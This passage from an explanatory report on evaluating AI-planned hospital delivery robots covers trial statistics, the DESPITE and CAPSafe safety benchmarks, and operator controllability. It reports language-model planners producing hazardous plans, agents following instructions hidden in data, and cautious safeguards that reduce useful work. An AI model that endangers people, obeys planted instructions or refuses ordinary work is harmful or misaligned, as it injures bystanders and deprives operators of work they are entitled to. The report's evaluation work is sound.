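The classical definition of reliability needs a clear notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser's team argues that AI agents currently have none of these. An agent may reach a correct result by an unsafe route, it may meet web pages and requests that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. The team therefore presents its metrics as a working substitute, and notes that software engineers also counted defects for years before they had formal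 models of reliability.

Pan and colleagues are more willing to keep the classical methods and reinterpret their terms. They treat retraining a model as a kind of repair, and exposure can mean miles, hours of work or calls to a tool. Rabanser's team also wants formal conditions eventually, so the two positions are closer than they sound. For a robot that carries trays around one building, the hospital can already specify what counts as a failure, which deliveries the robot will make and which corridors it will use. The hospital can therefore ask for the classical probability and, if it is low, use the newer metrics to find out why.

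### What ten robot trials can show

Trials with real robots are slow, so researchers often run few of them. A success rate from a small sample needs a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which covers automatic generation of robot behaviour, uses the Wilson interval. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z \approx 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

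$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With ten trials, the interval is very wide. Ten successes out of ten give 72% to 100%, nine give 60% to 98%, and five give 24% to 76%. The hybrid planner that Byrd and colleagues ran on a four-legged robot succeeded on all ten tasks, so its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 72%. The team listed only one result per task for each planner, so we can't tell from these results whether the robot would succeed twice in a row at the same task.

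Small samples can reveal large differences. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded on 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and on 10 of 10 with an improved version. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The Wilson intervals for the two success rates overlap slightly, but that doesn't prove the versions perform equally well.

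Smaller differences need far more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions). This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A sequential test, which lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%. For estimating a single success rate, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task. Near a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with ten runs and about 10 with 100.

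Many evaluations don't report enough for readers to work out the uncertainty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that the RoboArena project ran thousands of trials across seven institutions but didn't publish confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy. The survey also cites a worked example in which two policies had 20 trials each and scored 18 points apart, yet there was still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy was actually better.

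The formulas also assume that trials are independent. If a robot knocks over a bin on its third delivery, the bin may block the fourth and fifth. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) is a benchmark of simulated industrial jobs that follow one another without a reset. It recommends counting each whole run as one observation, or adjusting for the dependence between jobs, because counting each job separately makes the result look more certain than it is. By the same reasoning, a hospital that tests its robot for 20 days with 50 deliveries a day may have evidence closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,000.

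### Two results from November 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, at one plant in Hungary and one in Germany. This is a real achievement, since production lines are much less forgiving than a laboratory. But how much it shows about reliability depends heavily on the number of attempts, which Infobae does not give.

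| If 96% came from | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of ten in a row at each end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 attempts | 80–99% | 11–93% |
| 48 of 50 attempts | 87–99% | 24–89% |
| 96 of 100 attempts | 90–98% | 35–85% |
| 960 of 1,000 attempts | 95–97% | 57–74% |

The meaning of the 96% figure also depends on whether it counts brackets or finished trays. If the robot placed 96% of individual brackets correctly and a tray held ten, only about two-thirds of trays would be right at the first try. If 96% refers to finished trays, the robot's success rate for individual brackets is well above 96%. DeepMind says the robot corrects gaps in the trays by itself, which would raise the rate for finished trays.

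Closing the remaining 4% will be difficult, according to Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, quoted in UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of tasks. A hospital that needs only tray deliveries could reasonably choose accuracy.

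Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised for five episodes per task, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 scored episodes (Wilson interval 51% to 70%).

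That interval is rough because Astra's success varied widely by task. Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra did extremely well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse, but never got any laundry into the washing machine. The four strong tasks account for up to 40 of its 61 successes. For another 100 episodes of the same ten tasks, the plausible range is narrower than 51–70%, because results on some of the tasks hardly vary. The 61% is almost no help in predicting how Astra would do on an eleventh task. Astra's score of 71.0 on the same benchmark includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not a success rate.

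### The rule of three

A robot that hasn't failed yet presents a different statistical problem. Let $p$ be its true probability of failure. The chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a planner's failure rate is about 3% after 100 runs without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 such runs. If each run is a ten-minute delivery, that takes 500 hours of driving. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs.

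The rule of three gives a one-sided bound on the failure rate. A two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider, so *Physical AI* gives a lower success bound of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, whereas the rule gives 85%. With either bound, 20 perfect trials are compatible with a robot that fails on one delivery in seven.

Byrd's simulated tests show why the runs must also cover enough different tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as its language model, the hybrid planner succeeded in all 100 repeat runs, ten on each of ten tasks. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 3%, but the runs contain only ten different tasks. If the planner always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, repeating a task adds no information, and ten tasks without a failure give an upper bound of roughly 30%. In a separate test on all 134 tasks in the set, the planner failed on one, so the 3% bound turned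 out to be right, though the repeat runs alone could not have established it.

Simulation can somewhat reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explores how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real and simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials by up to a quarter when the two sets of results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated. Even if the full reduction applied here, the tester would still need 2,250 real deliveries.

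Testing alone cannot demonstrate reliability when failures are very rare. Demonstrating the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such an error. Engineers who claim that level of reliability have to combine trials with other evidence, for instance in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

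### When the model or the building changes

A confidence interval applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew the trials. If a robot makes 3,000 deliveries without a failure in one hospital, that is therefore weak evidence of its reliability in a hospital with steeper ramps, and no evidence of its reliability against an attacker who chooses the conditions in which it fails.

Robots that seemed ready have failed after small changes in their surroundings. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (Understanding Robots) collects several cases. A walking robot from Fauna Robotics handled almost every floor but tripped on a textured, high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics had tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, so the robot's software performed very differently. Robots themselves can also change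 over time. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position.

Software changes are easier to see but just as important. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model, its reference data or its tools change, and that engineers must document each change and retest whatever it affects. In the bottle experiment, Robocurve changed only the software between the Astra model and the arms, and success rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 while the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Another update could equally make a robot worse without changing the model's name on the data sheet.

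Retesting everything after each update may be impossible. A robot that makes 30 deliveries a day completes about 900 in a month. If the supplier updates the model monthly, a month without failures supports a claim of at most about one failure in 300 deliveries. A hospital that needs at most one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 deliveries without a failure, so it would have to keep the same version for more than three months or pool results from several identical robots. Pooling works only if the robots don't share a cause of failure, such as the same wrong map.

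## How is the safety of a robot's plans measured?

To measure the safety of a robot's plans, researchers give its planner tasks that contain a hazard and check whether the plans avoid it. They do most of this testing in text or simulation, where a dangerous plan can't hurt anyone. A reliability test, by contrast, counts how often a robot does what its owner requires.

### Judging the instruction or the plan

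Checking a robot's instructions isn't enough to ensure safety, because a planner can choose dangerous actions to carry out a harmless instruction. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the example "Place down the knife, a child is nearby". A robot could obey by putting the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or by shutting it in a drawer, which is safer.

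Judging those actions one at a time can also miss a danger. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that turns on a burner and then places napkins beside the stove. Each action looks safe if the burner is still off, as it is at the start, but together they can start a fire. A hazard in the room also doesn't make every action dangerous. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power strip next to a plant, where watering the plant could cause an electrical accident but moving the strip away is harmless. To judge safety correctly, an evaluator therefore needs the whole plan and the state of the room at each step.

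### How a program recognises danger

In April 2026 Zhang's team published DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. The team drew on household robot tasks, injury records from US emergency departments and a database of social norms. The tasks therefore cover physical dangers, such as burns, and what the team calls normative dangers, such as breaches of privacy.

The tasks are in PDDL, the planning language of the tray delivery. The team writes each danger as a conditional effect, which is an effect that an action has only when some fact is true. For the knife, it might look like this:

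```
(:action place-knife
  :parameters (?surface)
  :precondition (and (holding-knife)
                     (robot-at ?surface))
  :effect (and (knife-on ?surface)
               (not (holding-knife))
               (when (child-near ?surface)
                     (increase (danger) 1))))
```

The part that begins with "when" adds one to a danger counter if a child is near the surface. The language model that writes the plan doesn't receive that part or the counter, but it does receive the fact that a child is near the table, which is enough to work out the danger.

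In symbols, let $d_i$ be the counter after action $i$, $s_{i-1}$ the facts just before that action, $c_a$ the condition under which action $a$ is dangerous, and $\delta_a$ the amount it then adds. For an action with such a condition,

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_a & \text{if } c_a \text{ holds in } s_{i-1}, \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All other actions do not change the counter. A plan of $n$ actions is safe if it is feasible and $d_n \le d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the most danger that the tester will accept. In DESPITE, the counter starts at zero and $d_{\max}$ is also zero, so one triggered danger makes the plan unsafe. A kitchen robot therefore fails its task whether it risks over-salting a dish or leaves a knife near a child.

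The formalism also allows a negative $\delta_a$ for actions that reduce danger, such as mopping up a spill. Testers should use this option carefully, because the counter can still end at zero if a patient slips on the spill before the robot cleans it up.

### Feasibility, safety and safety intention

Zhang and colleagues compute four figures for each model:

- Feasibility, $F$, is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, whether or not it is safe.
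- Safety, $S$, is the share for which the plan reaches the goal and triggers no danger.
- Safety precision, $SP = S/F$, is the share of feasible plans that are safe.
- Safety intention, $SI$, is the share of all plans that trigger no danger, including plans that the robot could not carry out.

An impossible plan has no real outcome to check, so to measure safety intention, the program makes each action's preconditions true just before the action, applies the action's effects, and monitors the counter. Suppose a plan puts the knife in the drawer without opening the drawer first. The plan isn't feasible, so it counts against $F$ and $S$. But the program opens the drawer, the knife ends up inside, and the plan counts towards $SI$.

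For example, suppose a planner writes 100 plans. Of these, 80 are feasible, and 60 of the feasible plans are safe. Of the 20 infeasible plans, 10 trigger no danger. Then $F$ is 80%, $S$ is 60%, $SP$ is 75% and $SI$ is 70%.

"Safety intention" is an imperfect measure of intent because the program skips any action that the task doesn't define. A plan made entirely of invented actions therefore gets full marks. Zhang's team inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label every time, which suggests that such plans aren't common. However, they could still inflate the scores of very weak models, which write the most broken plans.

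### What 23 models did

The team tested 23 language models in November 2025 on 1,044 of the tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous plan on 28.3%.

| Model | $F$ | $SI$ | $F \times SI$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
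| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.2% | 47.2% | 25.1% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 51.4% | 46.4% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every task in DESPITE contains a danger, and the team chose these 1,044 because seven models had found them difficult, so the rates don't show how often a working robot would endanger people. If a hospital robot met a comparable danger on one delivery in 20, a 28.3% rate would mean a dangerous plan on about one delivery in 70, which is still far too many for a robot that carries medicines.

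Among the 18 open-source models, which ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), feasibility rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Safety intention rose by only 4.5 points and stayed between 38% and 57% for all 18 models. Only GPT-5 at high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro had much higher safety intention. All three are proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

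Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as $S \approx F \times SI$. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the product is $0.930 \times 0.503 = 46.8\%$, close to the 44.8% they observed. Over all 23 models, the product accounts for 99% of the variation in $S$. They conclude that larger open-source models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work, and only slightly because they avoid danger better.

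Part of that close fit follows from the definitions. $S$ always equals $F \times SP$, and when nearly every plan is feasible, $SP$ and $SI$ are almost equal. When almost no plan is feasible, both $S$ and $F \times SI$ are close to zero. The comparison is more informative for the three models with feasibility near 50%, and for all three $F \times SI$ is too high. For Qwen3-Coder it predicts 25.1%, about one and a half times the actual 16.8%. One possible reason is that the safe plan in DESPITE typically needs one more action than the dangerous one, which gives a weak planner another chance to make a mistake.

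The formula also doesn't explain why three models avoid danger so much better than the rest. Reasoning alone isn't enough, because it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's feasibility by 48 points, yet the model's safety intention was still below 57%. Being proprietary isn't enough either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 50.3% and 54.5%. The developers describe their training too vaguely for outsiders to identify the cause, and three models are a small group to generalise from.

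Tasks were harder to do safely when the safe plan needed more extra actions, and when the danger was normative. GPT-5 safely completed 86.9% of tasks with physical dangers, but only 63.5% of those with normative dangers. A robot's sensors can detect a physical danger such as a spill, but they can't detect a normative one, such as a patient not wanting her diagnosis read out in the corridor.

Irrelevant options also make plans less safe. When the team added between 2 and 64 useless actions to each of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced feasible plans almost every time, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points. A hospital robot has many skills that a given delivery doesn't need, so the main test, which left out such extra actions, may have made all the models look safer than they would be in practice.

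### Refusing, and checking each step

Older benchmarks put more weight on refusing hazardous instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks, including three for robots. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, has 750 simulated household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The planners in the original tests refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. AGENTSAFE, from 2025, has 8,100 hazardous instructions grouped by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. It scores perception, planning and execution separately. In its tests, even models that were good at detecting the hazards refused almost none of the instructions.

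IS-Bench, also from 2025, is closer to the knife problem because its instructions are ordinary household requests. It has 161 scenarios with 388 risks, and it checks safety both during the task and at the end. The order of actions often matters. For example, a robot should move paper towels away from the stove before it cooks. If it moves them afterward, the kitchen ends up in the same state, so a check only at the end would miss the mistake.

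| Benchmark | Size | Main test | Source of the safety verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (2024) | 750 tasks | Refuse hazardous instructions, carry out safe ones | Language model and simulator |
| AGENTSAFE (2025) | 1,350 hazardous tasks | Recognise and refuse hazards | Language model and simulator |
| IS-Bench (2025) | 161 scenarios | Do ordinary tasks safely, step by step | Rules in a simulator |
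| DESPITE (April 2026) | 12,279 tasks | Write a safe plan for an ordinary task | Rules in PDDL |
| CAPSafe (October 2026) | 1,000 actions and 243 planning tasks | Judge single actions, then write long, safe plans | Rules in a text simulator |

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, has much more crowded scenes. Its planning tasks average 96 objects, 12 potential hazards and about 21 steps. To microwave a slice of potato, for example, a planner may have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid an expired potato, and find a clean plate that isn't metal. Afterwards it must switch the microwave off and close it. The simulator checks for hazards before every action and again at the end.

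Farag's team also tested whether models could recognise the same kinds of danger in single actions, and found a wide gap between recognising danger and planning safely. Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of single actions correctly, the best result among nine models. In the planning test, it completed at most 31% of tasks safely, even when its prompt included written safety guidelines and examples of safe plans. Gemini 3 Pro completed 35.8% safely with a basic prompt and 78.2% when it had the guidelines and examples and could revise its plan before execution.

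When models failed, they usually caused the hazard during the task. With the fullest prompt, an average of 67% of unsafe runs had hazards only during execution. For Gemini 3 Pro, however, 62% of unsafe runs resulted from how it left the room, such as with a stove burner still on. A test that stopped when the food was ready would have missed these hazards.

CAPSafe also grades hazards as low, moderate, high or severe, whereas DESPITE uses a single threshold. Two language models assigned the grades, and a panel of three people ranked 30 pairs of hazards in the same order as the grades 93% of the time. With grades, a hospital could accept a robot that sometimes leaves a cupboard open and reject one that puts electrical equipment in water, even if both have the same overall score.

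### Scores for newer models

The models in DESPITE and CAPSafe date from 2025 or earlier. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulated household tasks. It focused on dangers that arise because one object is on top of, inside or close to another. For instance, if a vase stands on a box, the robot should take the vase off before it moves the box.

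This method attaches a safety condition $g$ to each risky action $a_{\text{risk}}$. Whenever the robot's action $a_k$ at step $k$ is $a_{\text{risk}}$, $g$ must already hold in the preceding state $s_{k-1}$. Taking the vase off after the risky action doesn't meet this requirement, and the vase may already be broken by then.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Safe share of completed tasks |
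|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 27% | 46% |

The table averages the three kinds of relation. The models chose one action at a time, using new images each time, and their prompt included an instruction to put special emphasis on safety. They still did nearly half of their completed tasks unsafely, or more than half in Gemini's case. Comparing these percentages with DESPITE's wouldn't show progress or decline, because the tasks differ and SafeRelBench also requires the model to interpret pictures. All three models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores don't show how safely the best current models plan.

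Yang's team also ran matched control tasks without the dangerous spatial relations, to test whether the original tasks were simply hard. Most models did much better on the control tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 safely completed all of those for closeness. But GPT-5.4 completed 86% of the control tasks for containers and only 3% of them safely. Those tasks contain other dangers, so spatial relations can't fully explain unsafe plans.

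### Caution and useful work

A robot that never leaves its dock would score perfectly on safety intention but zero on $S$, because $S$ requires the plan to reach its goal. Li, Fung and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed report safety without measuring useful work. Only one directly measures how often an agent refuses harmless requests.

Farag's results show that a safety figure can be misleading by itself. With the basic prompt, Gemini 3 Pro and the small model Qwen3-4B each triggered no hazards on 37.5% of tasks. But many of Qwen3-4B's runs were safe only because it never got far enough to cause harm. It completed only 30% of all tasks, compared with Gemini's 93%. Gemini completed 35.8% of all tasks safely, and Qwen3-4B 11.9%.

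Making a planner more careful can also reduce the number of tasks it completes safely. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its plans before execution, the share of tasks without a hazard rose from 61% to 70%. But the share it completed fell from 80% to 61%, and the share it completed safely fell from 53% to 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same review raised the share completed safely from 54% to 64%. A hospital therefore has to test such a safeguard with the model it will use.

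A robot should sometimes refuse an instruction, for example when a visitor tells it to leave somebody else's tablets on a patient's bed. DESPITE can't test for refusal because every task has a safe plan. A complete test would include instructions that no plan can carry out safely, ordinary instructions with a hidden hazard, and ordinary instructions with no hazard. The hazard-free tasks show whether a safeguard interferes with ordinary work. In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that their safeguarded planner completed 82% of such tasks, compared with 76% for the same model without the safeguard.

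### Model judges and fixed checks

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether a plan is safe. This method can catch dangers that nobody wrote down, and it works on any plan written in ordinary language. However, the model may judge the same plan differently from one run to the next, and its judgment can be wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested how well three model judges identify unsafe plans by comparing their verdicts with those of experts. Three experts labelled a random 1% of the team's 13,692 training plans, about 137, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The team scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of unsafe plans that a judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Single judges scored 90–92%, and a majority vote of all three scored 95.7% and agreed with the experts on 96% of plans. The prompt helped the judges by including a safety precaution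 that the team had prepared for each task.

Agreement of 96% may be good enough to compare planners that often produce unsafe plans, but not to approve one that rarely does. Suppose 10 of a planner's 1,000 plans are unsafe, and the judges mislabel 4% of both the safe and the unsafe plans. They would flag about 40 safe plans and nine or ten unsafe ones. The planner's measured rate of unsafe plans would be about 5% instead of 1%, and engineers would have to read about 50 plans to find the unsafe ones. As planners become safer, the judges' mistakes account for a larger share of the flagged plans.

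A fixed check like DESPITE's always gives the same result for the same plan, which helps an engineer tell whether an update made a planner safer. But like any test against a written requirement, it misses hazards that nobody wrote down, such as a child who can open the knife drawer.

Language models also helped write DESPITE's rules. DeepSeek-V3.1 drafted the tasks and their dangers. An automatic check removed 46% of 33,728 drafts, and human reviewers then rejected about a third of the rest. They rejected more than half of the drafts that were based on social norms, where people disagree most about what counts as harm. The program's verdicts are fully repeatable, but their accuracy therefore depends on how well the reviewers checked the drafts.

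The two methods work best on different dangers. A hospital could write fixed checks for the dangers it knows, such as medicine within a patient's reach, and have model judges and staff read a sample of approved plans to find dangers the rules miss. The hospital could then add a rule for each new danger they find.

### Whether benchmarks agree

If benchmarks measured one general quality called safety, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Li, Fung and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 12 models and four benchmarks for software agents. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, instructions hidden in data (two benchmarks), and breaking rules to reach a target. The team measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. Leaving ties aside, for $m$ benchmarks and $n$ models,

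$$W = \frac{12\left[(R_1 - \bar{R})^2 + \dots + (R_n - \bar{R})^2\right]}{m^2(n^3 - n)},$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. The result was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so the team found no evidence of agreement. Four random rankings would average 0.25. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on harmful requests and the safest on one of the two tests of hidden instructions.

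This is weaker evidence against safety benchmarks in general than it may seem. On the other test of hidden instructions, ten of the 12 models scored zero, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. The benchmarks also cover different risks, so there's no contradiction if a model refuses to help criminals but follows hidden instructions. The study does show that a supplier can't use a good result on one kind of risk as evidence about another.

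None of the four benchmarks involves a robot, but DESPITE and CAPSafe share at least four models. The CAPSafe figures below come from the basic prompt.

| Model | Safe and successful, DESPITE | Safe and successful, CAPSafe | No danger triggered, DESPITE | No danger triggered, CAPSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 35.8% | 71.6% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8% | 25.9% | 50.3% | 31.3% |
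| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.3% | 16.1% | 51.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6% | 11.9% | 45.2% | 31.7% |

The two benchmarks rank the four models in the same order on safe success. On avoiding danger, both rank Gemini 3 Pro first but put the other three in opposite orders, though some of those differences are too small to mean much. The agreement on safe success may therefore come mostly from planning ability, which both safe-success scores include. Four models are too few to confirm this, but a buyer should at least ask for separate figures for planning ability and avoiding danger.

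### From a correct plan to a safe movement

A plan that passes every check in text can still injure someone when a robot carries it out. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning in language leaves out force, friction, timing and uncertainty, which largely determine physical safety. The paper bases this argument on how physical systems behave and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

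Suppose the hospital robot's plan includes the step "move to the bedside". If the grip of its wheels limits its braking, a robot travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At one metre per second on a dry floor with $\mu = 0.5$, it stops in about 10 centimetres. On a freshly mopped floor with $\mu = 0.1$, it needs about 51. The planner's description of the step is the same in both cases, and so is the verdict of any program that checks only the plan. The patient's foot may be 30 centimetres away.

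Grip force causes a similar problem, because the plan leaves it to the motion controller. A grip that suits a steel mug will crush a paper cup and spill hot tea on someone's lap.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct decision can come too late if the safety check is slow. They add that small errors can build up over a long series of movements, so a robot that is a centimetre off at the pharmacy may be much further off by the time it reaches the bed.

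Benchmarks in text and simulation leave out many of the conditions a robot faces in real use. CAPSafe's simulator omits navigation, and Yang's team acknowledges that SafeRelBench doesn't capture noisy sensors, imprecise motors or the presence of people. Zhang and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on failures in real use, since a model that plans dangerously from a complete and unambiguous description is unlikely to do better with a camera. This is plausible for the same model on the same tasks, but a finished robot could fail less often because it may have precondition checks, force limits or a second planner that stops a bad plan. Zhang's team tested none of these safeguards.

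Li, Yan and colleagues tested their planners on a real robot arm. They ran four tasks ten times each, with a risk of electric shock, fire, a falling object or contaminated food. The robot had only its own camera's view, so a hazard could drop out of sight before it mattered. With GPT-4o, now an old model, planning alone, the arm completed the task in all 40 runs but did so safely in only two. The team then added a memory of objects the robot had already seen and a separate model that used this memory to check each action. With these additions, the arm completed all 40 runs safely, an improvement that measuring task success alone would have missed.

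The result is encouraging but rests on only four tasks. The memory also holds only what the camera has seen, and the team notes that the planner cannot foresee a danger from an object that has never been in view. It would therefore not account for the patient with the walking frame standing behind the closed ward door.

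## What makes a planner controllable, and how is control tested?

A planner is controllable if an operator can intervene in its work. Car engineers and scheduling researchers use the word for two other properties, so a supplier's "controllability analysis" may not cover operator intervention. In road-vehicle safety, controllability is people's ability to react in time to avoid harm. In temporal planning, which deals with the timing and order of actions, it is a robot's ability to keep to a schedule when it can't choose how long some things take. A hospital has reason to care about all three properties, and each needs a different test.

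### Control points and handovers

In ISO/IEC's controllability specification, a control point is a part of a system's interface where an operator can apply control, such as a switch, a software function or a receiver for signals. The hospital robot might have a red button on its body, a pause command on the nurses' tablet, a joystick mode for porters and a remote link for the manufacturer. The control points that serve a particular purpose make up a span of control. The span for stopping the robot might include all four points, and the span for changing its map only the remote link.

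In a transfer of control, one operator releases the control points and another takes them over. Neither step moves the robot by itself. If a porter lets go of the joystick before the remote engineer has taken over, nobody is steering. The specification allows a takeover to include a confirmation, which would tell the porter when it's safe to let go.

Every intervention also uses time, space, energy and materials, and affects the surroundings. Stopping the robot in a corridor delays the medicine and may leave too little room for a bed to pass. When these demands and effects are large, they can affect safety indirectly. A nurse who knows that the robot takes ten minutes to restart after each press of the button may wait to see whether it recovers on its own.

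A system is in a safe state when nothing unwanted, including a loss of control, is happening or will follow. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or carry out instructions that would otherwise be feasible. ISO/IEC lists a lost connection, a defect and a shortage of resources among the possible causes. If the tablet is the robot's only control point, the robot is out of control whenever it enters a lift with no wireless signal, even if it drives perfectly. A button on the robot's body would let people control it there without a signal.

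The specification recommends that designers choose states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe, and that a tester can reach through defined operations. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which the law requires for some systems.

### Reacting in time

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that these people can include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver. The standard has four classes:

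| Class | Meaning | A delivery robot drifts towards |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | A visitor who sees it coming and has plenty of room |
| C1 | Simply controllable | A nurse who has to step aside |
| C2 | Normally controllable | A patient with a walking frame |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | A patient lying on a trolley |

The right-hand column is only an illustration. The current edition of the risk assessment part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) applies to series-production road vehicles, so a hospital would have to adapt the idea. ISO has marked this edition for revision.

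Engineers assign a safety integrity level based on the controllability class, the severity of the possible injury and the probability of being in the dangerous situation. Levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and low risks get no special level. For a common situation that could kill someone, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

NHTSA's analysis of a lane-centring system considered a failure to steer enough to stay in the lane. The system needed level B if the driver was paying attention and level D for the same failure if not. The analysts had evidence that a distracted driver could start steering about 0.7 seconds after an alert, but other studies suggested that a driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. They chose C3 for cars that don't rely on a driver at all, since such a car may not have a steering wheel.

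Under that approach, every driverless vehicle gets the worst class, however good its backup systems are. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose measuring transferability and predictability instead. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a dedicated fallback system and reach a low-risk state before the fault can cause harm. Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate the vehicle's movements before they have to respond. Both measures also suit a delivery robot, which has no driver either. Even though the patient with the walking frame can't take over the robot, she can keep out of its way if she can tell where it's going.

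### Keeping to a schedule

Suppose the hospital robot calls a nurse, who arrives 5 to 10 minutes later. The robot decides when to hand over the tray, but it can't decide when she arrives. Researchers model such problems as a simple temporal network with uncertainty, which lists the events, the limits on the time between them, and the durations that the robot can't control. If the call happens at minute 0, the nurse arrives at minute $n$ and the robot hands over the tray at minute $h$, then the model for a handover within two minutes of her arrival is

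$$5 \le n \le 10, \qquad 0 \le h - n \le 2.$$

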